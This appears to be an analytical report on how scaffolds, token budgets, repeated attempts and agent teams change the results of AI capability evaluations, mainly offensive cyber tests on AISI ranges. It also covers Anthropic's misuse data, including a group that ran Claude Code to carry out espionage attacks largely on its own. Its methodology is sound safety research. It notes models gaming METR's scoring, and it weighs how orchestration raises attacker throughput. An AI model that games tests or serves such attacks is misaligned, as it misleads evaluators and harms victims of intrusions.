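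Real attackers would face obstacles that these agents did not. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most organizations' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services.

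The ranges provide strong evidence that a good enough model doesn't need an attack toolkit. We can't tell from them how much a toolkit would help, because the published results come from AISI's own setup, with no specialized scaffold for comparison. A better scaffold could hardly have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy, though it might have saved time and money. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, may have failed because it lacked the ability, or it might have succeeded with more help. AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. It had already warned in May that the simple scaffold and tight token limit in its shorter tests understated what models could do.

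Success with a plain scaffold therefore shows that a model is dangerous, but failure doesn't show that it is safe. If premise 2 were true in general, failure would be just as informative.

### What separates high-risk attackers

Records of misuse show what attackers do with models in practice, whereas tests like these measure what an agent can do when evaluators choose the target and cover the costs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

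The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones more than technical skill does. Orchestration here means how an attacker sets up AI agents to carry out the stages of an attack in sequence without human help.

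The data support the point about skill fairly well. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27. Whether the attacker used a chat window, Anthropic's API or Claude Code made no detectable difference.

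There is much less evidence about orchestration. ATT&CK has no category for it, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts. The kind of work that accounts gave the model did statistically distinguish the riskiest ones. The 54 accounts that used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The argument about orchestration relies mainly on one attacker, GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in its scaffold, which ran Claude Code on a Kali Linux machine, connected it to open-source penetration testing tools, and had it carry out most stages of the attacks on its own. One case can't show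 that scaffolding generally separates high-risk attackers from medium-risk ones. The score may also favor such attackers by design, since it gives points for the model's contribution to the harm. Guru and colleagues put part of the claim in the future tense, writing that "the differentiator will become the scaffolding".

The sample is also limited to people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it may miss attackers who hid their work well or used other companies' models.

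### Orchestration and the third premise

According to premise 3, risk depends only on how well the agent performs its tasks. If GTG-1002's scaffold let Claude complete attacks it would otherwise have failed, the case counts against premise 2 but not premise 3. But a scaffold can also increase risk without making any single attack more likely to succeed, by reducing the human work each attack requires.

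Suppose an attacker has H hours a week to spend, each attempt takes h hours of human attention, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected number of successful attacks per week is then

(H / h) × p.

An attacker who works 40 hours a week, spends 8 hours on each attempt and has a 20% chance of success can expect one successful attack a week. If a scaffold cuts the human work to half an hour per attempt and the chance of success stays the same, the attacker can make 80 attempts a week and expect 16 successes, provided that there are enough similar targets and money for the model fees. Both setups would get the same score on a capability test that measures only the chance of success per attempt.

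Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who worked roughly this way. In most of its cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The attackers included a state espionage group, but also a lone hacktivist and several individual criminals, each of whom sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic argues that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. The cases show that agents can replace a good deal of human labor and expertise. They don't show how often an unskilled attacker succeeds, because Anthropic selected them as especially notable, and the reports don't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

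One reply is that orchestration is becoming a standard product feature, so it will soon no longer distinguish one attacker from another. The November 2025 attackers had to build their own system, but Anthropic reported that by September 2026 their way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can download a public framework such as PentAGI that provides much of the same scaffolding. Ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code also include many of the necessary parts, such as helper agents. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts had already misused Claude Code.

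Stronger models may also need less external orchestration. The agents on Zero Energy worked for many hours toward a single stated objective, choosing their own next steps. Attacking many targets at once would still require starting many such runs, but a short script can do that.

The reply is persuasive about specialized scaffolds. If a free framework or a general coding agent organizes an attack as well as a custom system does, an attacker gains little by building one, and knowing who has built one tells us little about who is dangerous. The reply is less persuasive for the whole argument, because a feature that everyone has can still raise total harm. This also limits what we can infer from the finding that choice of interface made no difference to risk. Most of the accounts used the same agentic product, and the comparison didn't include a world without such a product.

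An evaluator who accepts the reply should also assume that attackers have helper agents, saved notes and a way to run many attacks in parallel. A plain shell in the simplest loop provides none of these by itself. A model with a shell and access to further model calls could build them, and the strongest models might. Until a test shows that a particular model does so reliably, its score in a plain loop may understate both how often its attacks would succeed and how many an attacker could run.

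## Token budgets, repeated attempts and cost

An agent can't use shell commands to raise its token limit or pay for another attempt. Budgets and costs are also a test of premise 3, because if two agents succeed equally often, one may still be more dangerous if it costs far less per success or can keep working for far longer.

### Larger budgets in hacking tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and the AI security company Irregular each gave models much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

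Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-point gain takes log₂(50/2) ≈ 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At the same rate, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 660 million tokens per attempt. The real gain per doubling is uncertain because AISI had enough runs to show that success rises with budget but too few to estimate the rates precisely.

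AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for seven models on two of its cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement.

The 59% appears to be a relative gain in steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on the corporate range with 10 million tokens. A 59% gain would bring it to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for it in April. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Increasing the token budget tenfold therefore added about 70% as many steps as the eighteen months of model development between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6.

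Software tasks may benefit less from larger token budgets, since quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget in METR's tests barely changed its time horizon. At the rate in AISI's example, the same increase would have added about 11 percentage points to the success rate.

One plausible explanation is that agents in hacking tests can usually detect that they haven't finished. An agent that hasn't found the hidden text keeps looking, whereas an agent writing software may submit a flawed program with most of its budget unspent, in which case a larger budget wouldn't have helped. But METR's result is a preliminary measurement of one model, and AISI leaves open whether its own finding extends beyond hacking.

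### Compressing the history

A generous token limit is not enough for very long runs, because total token use grows with the square of the number of steps. This happens because the scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds g tokens to the conversation, n steps use about gn²/2 input tokens.

In two of Liu and Han's comparisons, a typical step added between 650 and 1,300 tokens to the conversation. At 1,000 tokens per step, an agent fills a 200,000-token context window after 200 steps. By then it has used about 20 million tokens, because each step processes the whole conversation again. A plain loop that never trims the conversation has to stop there, even if its budget is 50 million tokens.

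AISI got past this limit with compaction, which compresses the earlier conversation so that the agent can keep track of more history in the same window. Irregular did something similar. Compaction is part of the scaffold, so two agents could score the same on a test that allows 5 million tokens and then differ sharply at 50 million because only the one with compaction can continue.

AISI could not measure how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Older models gained less from large budgets with the same type of scaffold, so compaction alone isn't enough.

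Compaction, which compresses an agent's history, may also rescue fewer runs than expected. Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window on 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest software tasks when it ran in mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction. Claude Code and OpenCode both have it, but between them they solved only 3 of those 11 tasks. Many of the runs that overflowed were probably failing already.

Compaction is useful for any long task, and ordinary coding agents include it. The need for it is a good reason to add it to the plain loop, but not a reason to build a scaffold specifically for hacking.

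### Repeated attempts

Instead of one long run, an attacker can pay for many short ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 5% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The table applies the formula to AISI's hypothetical model, assuming that success rises by 5.4 points per doubling and that every attempt uses its full budget.

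| Tokens per attempt | Success per attempt | Tokens per success | Chance of at least one success for 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | 72% (25 attempts) |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million | 62% (5 attempts) |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | 30% (1 attempt) |

Short attempts look much better in the last column only because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. A 5% success rate is usually an average over many targets. If the agent can always break into 5% of the targets and never into the rest, 20 attempts at each will still succeed on only 5%. If it has a 10% chance per attempt on half the targets and no chance on the others, 20 attempts at each will succeed on about 44%. If an attack takes 20 million tokens of accumulated work, no number of separate 2-million-token attempts will complete it.

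Repeated attempts by real agents are far from independent. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, a second attempt by a model that solves half the tasks adds only about 6.5 points to the share solved at least once. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, the second would add 25 points. David and Gervais's three copies of a hacking agent also gained less from repetition than independent attempts would have.

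The attacker also has to recognize success. Someone who has taken control of a server knows it, and a script can check for it. But someone who asks for a technical answer they can't verify will have 20 answers after 20 attempts, perhaps one of them right. Picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 5%.

A failed attempt may lock an account or alert security staff, which makes every later attempt less likely to succeed. Simple repetition therefore adds most to the risk when success is easy to verify and failure goes unnoticed.

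### Cost per success

Irregular proposes judging whether an attack is affordable by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c/p.

The number of tokens used per success should be high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed, fall as the budget grows, and rise again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. In the hypothetical example, the minimum is about 37 million tokens per success, at a budget of about 3 million tokens per attempt. The agent succeeds only 8% of the time at that budget, so an attacker's most efficient budget can be far too small to show the model's full ability.

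Long runs cost less than their token count multiplied by the list price. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $8 per million input tokens, so 50 million would cost $400. But most of an agent's input is text the model has already processed, which providers charge much less for. If nearly all the text were repeated, a 90% discount would reduce the $400 to about $40.

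### How much scaffolds change the cost

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, appears to offer strong evidence that scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in token use. It tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the OpenCode scaffold solved 50% of the tasks and used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, including tokens spent on failures. The Goose scaffold solved 48% and used about 28,000, roughly one-fortieth as many.

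Goose's figure of about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 700 per turn, is suspiciously low for an agent that sends its instructions and a growing conversation to the model every turn. The researchers relied on Goose's own counter, which probably leaves out most of the repeated text. The paper argues that the ratio is sound because Goose reports a total, but that doesn't help if the total is incomplete. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands, which include repeated text, differ by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax M2.5.

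*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) measured tokens more consistently by sending almost all requests through a single proxy. The agents had to find an issue in a GitHub repository, apply a supplied patch and open a request to merge it. A model with 27 billion parameters used 17,416 tokens in a minimal scaffold called Tau and 2.4 million in Codex, 139 times as many.

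However, the Codex run also had a catalog of 44 MCP tools attached, and the Tau run had none. Among the model's successful runs with only command-line tools, the range was still about 18-fold. That is well beyond chance, since repeated runs of the same setup typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and by 5.4 at most. But the 18-fold range comes from one fairly easy task.

The two plainest scaffolds were the cheapest in that study. An attacker can avoid the expensive ones, so their cost doesn't make a model safer. Premise 3 depends on whether some other scaffold is much cheaper than the plain loop. The table compares scaffolds using Liu and Han's costs for their 45 hardest tasks. It gives the average cost per attempt as a multiple of the cost in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over runs where there was more than one.

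| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0.53 |
| HY4-Preview | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Switching from the plain loop to the cheapest scaffold roughly halves the cost for two models but saves nothing for Opus 5.5, the strongest model. The plain loop's instructions and tool descriptions take up only about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code, but it can lose this advantage by taking more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, averaged 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Adding a planner and an evaluator to Bouchari and colleagues' hacking agents produced a similar saving, cutting the cost per success by a little under half.

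An attacker with M dollars to spend can expect M × p / c successes, so halving the cost per attempt doubles the expected successes if p stays the same. Premise 3 is therefore false for attackers who are short of money. But a factor of two is small compared with other influences on cost. On AISI's hardest range, for example, switching from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median cost by more than half.

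A loop without compaction never succeeds at an attack that takes more steps than the context window can hold, so its cost per success has no upper limit.

### Teams of agents

An operator can also spend a large budget on many agents at once. Teams often do better than single agents, but they usually use more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, a multi-agent system that beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. The multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from teamwork.

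The same problem affects a much larger experiment at Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one of which led the rest, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had a shell, a file editor and proof-checking software in its own sandbox, and the agents shared their work through a code repository and a database.

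In September, dozens of agents had needed 11 days for the first such proof. A researcher directed them, and they used Prove2Me, a specialized platform that tracked which statements remained unproved. Early attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The team of 1,000 succeeded with general tools and about a third as many output tokens, which fits the claim that newer models need less specialized scaffolding.

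It is weak evidence for that claim because several things changed at once. The second team ran a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas from the first project. Both projects used teams, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of total compute either.

The team clearly gained time. It put in about 28,700 agent-hours, which would take one agent working at the same pace more than three years. It also used about 2 billion output tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, not counting input tokens.

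*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of teamwork from that of extra attempts by comparing teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with the best result from the same number of independent agents. Every agent had the same resources. The teammates had no assigned roles and shared findings through a common folder. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, teams of five completed 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents.

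The teams used nearly twice as many tokens, but that doesn't explain their lead. Matching a team of five took 33 independent agents and about 4.9 times the team's tokens. In one game, 64 single attempts all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest rate consistent with 64 failures, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be only about 21%.

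These gains came from only four of the 25 games. With fewer than about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better than teams, because the teams spent too much of their budget on coordination. On Terminal-Bench, where agents had no reliable way to tell which partial solution was better, a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they coordinate as equals.

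The most directly relevant evidence on hacking is less favorable to teamwork. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent agents but used more tokens and searched more widely. Within the area both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Most of the coordinating agents' advantage may therefore have come from searching more widely, which an attacker could also do by paying for more independent agents.

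Agents on a running team can communicate through a shell, as they did through Park and colleagues' shared folder and Anthropic's database. But starting a large team takes resources outside any one agent's machine. When Anthropic tried to run 100 agents on a single computer, more than half of the runs exhausted the available memory, disk space or processing power, so the team of 1,000 needed a separate virtual machine for each agent.

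## What capability evaluations should measure

A test score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, but an evaluator of dangerous abilities usually wants to know the most that anyone could get the model to do. Let p(m, s, b) be the share of test tasks that model m solves with scaffold s and budget b. A test estimates p for one choice of s and b. The model's ability is the maximum of p over all the scaffolds and budgets its users might realistically have.

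No single choice can exceed that maximum, so every score is a lower bound on ability unless something such as luck, memorized answers or cheating has raised it. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimate would have been 3 hours and 50 minutes if METR had accepted runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task. Faulty tasks lower scores, and leaving out seven of them raised the original estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

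Some lower bounds on capability are much closer to a model's maximum than others. As Starace notes, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, but it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. A difference between two models' scores may partly reflect how much scaffold tuning each model received.

### A threshold that depends on the scaffold

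Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 60% of the tasks in some test. On CORE-Bench, which doesn't measure anything dangerous, GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI. If a test of dangerous capabilities gave the same results, an evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that the model needs no extra safeguards, even though its score in Codex CLI is far above the threshold.

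The usual error bars don't protect against this mistake, because they account for chance in the sample of tasks but not for the choice of scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues give a 95% interval of 36.2% to 66.1% for the CORE-Agent score on 39 tasks. The interval includes 60%, so a careful evaluator might hesitate, but its upper end is almost 29 points below the score in Codex CLI. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to about 46% to 56%, and the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong answer.

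Testing every model in the same scaffold doesn't solve the problem either. Opus 4.6 solved every task with the CORE-Agent scaffold, so a rule based only on CORE-Agent results would require safeguards for Opus 4.6 but not for GPT-5.4. But the two models scored less than 3 points apart in their makers' own products.

### The best of several scaffolds

An evaluator can avoid many such mistakes by trying several scaffolds and keeping the highest score, but that introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator runs each on 40 tasks. By chance, some will score above 50% and some below. If the results are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about

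0.5 + 1.16 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.59.

The square root is the standard deviation of one score, about 8 points, and 1.16 is the average maximum of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single scaffold has a 13% chance of reaching the 60% threshold by luck, so the chance that at least one of the five reaches it is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%.

Real scores on the same tasks are not independent, since an easy task is easy in every scaffold. If rerunning an agent changes only 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hardest software tasks, the 0.5 × 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.065 and the average maximum falls to about 55%. A larger test also lowers the average maximum, to less than 53% with 500 tasks even if the scores were independent.

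Choosing the best result separately for each task inflates the score much more. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best tested agent on each task. This was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used the figure only to check that its tasks were hard enough to measure longer time horizons, and warned that it was biased upward because it used the result of whichever agent was luckiest on each task.

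Evaluators can fix this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. In the example with five equal scaffolds, the winner would average 50% on the new tasks, because its earlier luck would not carry over. METR now works this way. It compares scaffolds, including ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, on a small development set, picks one, and then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

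A small development set can lead evaluators to select the wrong scaffold. If one scaffold truly solves 60% of tasks and another 50%, and each is tested on 40 independent tasks, the better one will score higher only about 80% of the time. When the worse one is selected, the reported score is still a fair estimate of that scaffold's performance, but it is a looser lower bound on the model's ability.

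Overlooking a dangerous model is usually worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, so it is sensible to estimate the score without bias and then add an explicit margin. This is better than keeping the inflated maximum as a precaution, because the inflation depends on how many scaffolds and tasks the evaluator happened to use, not on how much the score would rise with better elicitation.

### Which failures to correct

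Evaluators also have to decide what to do when an agent fails for a trivial reason. Guidance from METR (2024) divides failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For instance, an agent that checks each step carefully may run out of tokens.

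METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures even on the test set, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They should try to fix real failures on the development set but leave any that remain on the test set. They can either correct or leave failures that METR classes as tradeoffs. Under these rules, an evaluator would have corrected the run that CORE-Agent stopped after eight messages because of the format of GPT-5.4's output. The many runs in which GPT-5.4 calculated the wrong quantity are harder to classify, because they look like real failures but most of the errors disappear when GPT-5.4 uses Codex CLI instead.

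The guidance therefore also tells evaluators to use the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. A plain loop that never trims the conversation does not meet the last requirement. At the end, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking that declaration later by having another team try to improve the performance.

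METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Letting evaluators correct failures also gives them a lot of discretion. METR tries to limit this discretion by having evaluators explain every failure, so that an outsider can check the transcripts, and by treating a drop in the total score after exclusions and reruns as a warning sign.

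### How large the elicitation gap is

The most direct estimate comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in one simple scaffold ("low elicitation") and compared the results with the best scores on the public leaderboard ("high elicitation"). Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

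The simple scaffold already had a shell, a Python tool and a file editor, so lack of shell access can't explain the 29-point gap. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the gap to additional inference and to prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate ones for finding the bug and writing tests. Their own agent stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, so a larger budget might have closed part of the gap. The best public score may also have benefited from luck because it is the highest of many, but with 500 tasks, luck could add only a few points.

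They then used release dates and chatbot ratings to forecast the scores of the best models in January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, a gap of 33 points. Around that time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic reported 80.9% from its own setup. The high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high, and the low-elicitation forecast was more than 20 points too low. mini-SWE-agent allows longer runs than Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold did, and memorized solutions probably raised both scores. Even so, the gap on this benchmark had shrunk to a few points in about a year.

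The observed gap between low and high elicitation also depends on how much work people have put into raising scores. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. They think the gap is smaller there because far fewer people had worked on raising Cybench scores. A small gap on a neglected benchmark is therefore weak evidence that better elicitation would add little, and tests of dangerous abilities are more likely to be neglected than popular programming benchmarks.

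AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. That range covers prompting, tools and repeated sampling as well as scaffolds, so it doesn't show how much a specialized scaffold adds to a model that already has shell access.

Published research also often tests models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. It measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by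 about 4 points a year.

The size of this lag is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read stated one. Among the 746 scored papers with a stated date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The lag is also a difference between models, not between two ways of running the same model, and nobody reran the tests to see whether a newer model would have changed the conclusions.

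The audit's findings about missing settings are more relevant to scaffolds. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that small losses from several settings can add up. If nine settings each retained 90% of a model's performance and the losses compounded, only 39% would remain. This is more an illustration of the danger than an estimate, because in practice the losses interact and a good setting can compensate for a bad one. But a reader can't judge how loose a lower bound is without knowing how the evaluator obtained it.

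### Choosing a policy

Evaluators have four main options, which they can combine.

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed general scaffold | Cheap, and easy to repeat for each new model | Underestimates a model that works badly in that scaffold |
| The best of several, chosen on separate tasks | Catches many bad fits | Costs more, and covers only the scaffolds tried |
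| The developer's own product | Shows what ordinary users get | May have habits suited to a human user, and may change between versions |
| A safety margin added to the score | Allows for elicitation that nobody has tried | Nobody knows the right size |

A fixed scaffold is most useful for following trends, because the method stays the same as the models change. Pimpale and colleagues used one for that reason. GPT-5.4's result in CORE-Agent shows that a fixed scaffold is a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe.

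A developer's own product may not be the best scaffold for measuring what its model can do. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the Codex scaffold, the estimated time horizon was below one hour, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. METR had expected that a model trained for Codex might do better there than GPT-5 had. The two measurements didn't use exactly the same tasks, but testing the model only in Codex would probably have badly underestimated it.

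METR's report on that model also shows how a safety margin can work. To cover six months of further development, METR projected the time horizon forward under pessimistic assumptions and got 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that most reasonable versions of the projection would stay below 20 hours, still less than it thought a model would need to pose the catastrophic risks under study. The method depends on progress continuing at roughly its past rate. It also requires tests that can measure time horizons that long, and METR has since warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

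A margin for elicitation alone is harder to set. A margin of 29 points, the gap from 2025, would have been far too large for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too small for GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, where the gap was almost 44 points. Evaluators should therefore base the margin on recent models, similar tasks and the scaffold actually used.

A plain shell agent is good enough when no plausible improvement to the scaffold could change the decision. If the score is already above the danger threshold and the agent didn't cheat, a better scaffold can only confirm the result. If the score is very low, the model may stay below the threshold even after the evaluator adds a generous margin for better scaffolding.

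For a plain loop, a cautious margin might be 28 points, the largest estimate of how much Opus 4.7 lost on GAIA by running in ReAct. If the threshold is 60%, the upper end of the 95% interval for the plain agent's score must then be below 32%. To meet that condition, the agent could solve at most 7 tasks on a 40-task test (17.5%), or about 28% of the tasks on a 500-task test. If it scores between that limit and the threshold, the evaluator can't draw a conclusion without trying other scaffolds.

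Before accepting even a very low score, the evaluator should confirm that the agent had compaction, that a larger token budget would add little, and that the transcripts show few spurious failures. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, which is good evidence that budget was not the constraint on those tasks. AISI's hacking tests would not have passed the same check, because success kept rising up to 50 million tokens.

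### What companies report and what the EU asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for their main models at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported using scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts in some of their tests. The paper's table lists no elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have done such work without publishing it, but outsiders can't tell how much their test results might understate what the models can do.

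The three that did report gave different amounts of detail. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described resets and automatic summarizing in a test of the model's ability to find software flaws, and said it revised prompts after studying failures in tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges and used scaffolds where it considered them relevant, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it did not specify which tests had them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model or to a basic setup.

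The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets a standard for this. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and the code's examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and larger inference budgets. At a minimum, evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are studying and "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)".

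These requirements can call for different scaffolds. To match an attacker, an evaluator has to include at least the attack frameworks that anyone can download, and probably a custom one if the attacker is a state-backed group. To match the expected use, the evaluator should test the model in the products that will contain it. AISI's protocol also matches elicitation to types of attacker with different technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. Under either document, an evaluator can't assume that a plain shell is enough, but neither states how many scaffolds to try.

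The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also requires signatories to pay for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and for engineers to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, longer than METR's usual one to two weeks.

A separate rule in the code depends more on the choice of scaffold than its wording suggests. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on some lightweight benchmarks. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external testing. If CORE-Bench were the benchmark and Opus 4.6 the approved model, GPT-5.4 would meet this condition when run in CORE-Agent, where it scored 49 points lower. In OpenCode it scored 2.5 points higher, so it might not meet the condition there. The code requires a safety margin for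 measurement error, and evaluators should count the choice of scaffold as part of that error.

### Ability and conduct

Lower-bound reasoning applies to what a model can do. Evaluators also test how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users or refuses harmless requests. For these traits, they want to know how the model behaves in the scaffold people will use, rather than find a maximum, and good behavior in one scaffold doesn't limit how badly the model might behave in another.

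Gringras ran one of the largest controlled tests of whether scaffolds change such scores, collecting 62,808 responses before exclusions. The models answered the same questions directly and in three scaffolds. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Overall, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1% in a ReAct loop and 75.0% when a second model call criticized the first answer. It fell to 68.6% in the scaffold that split up each question and merged the answers.

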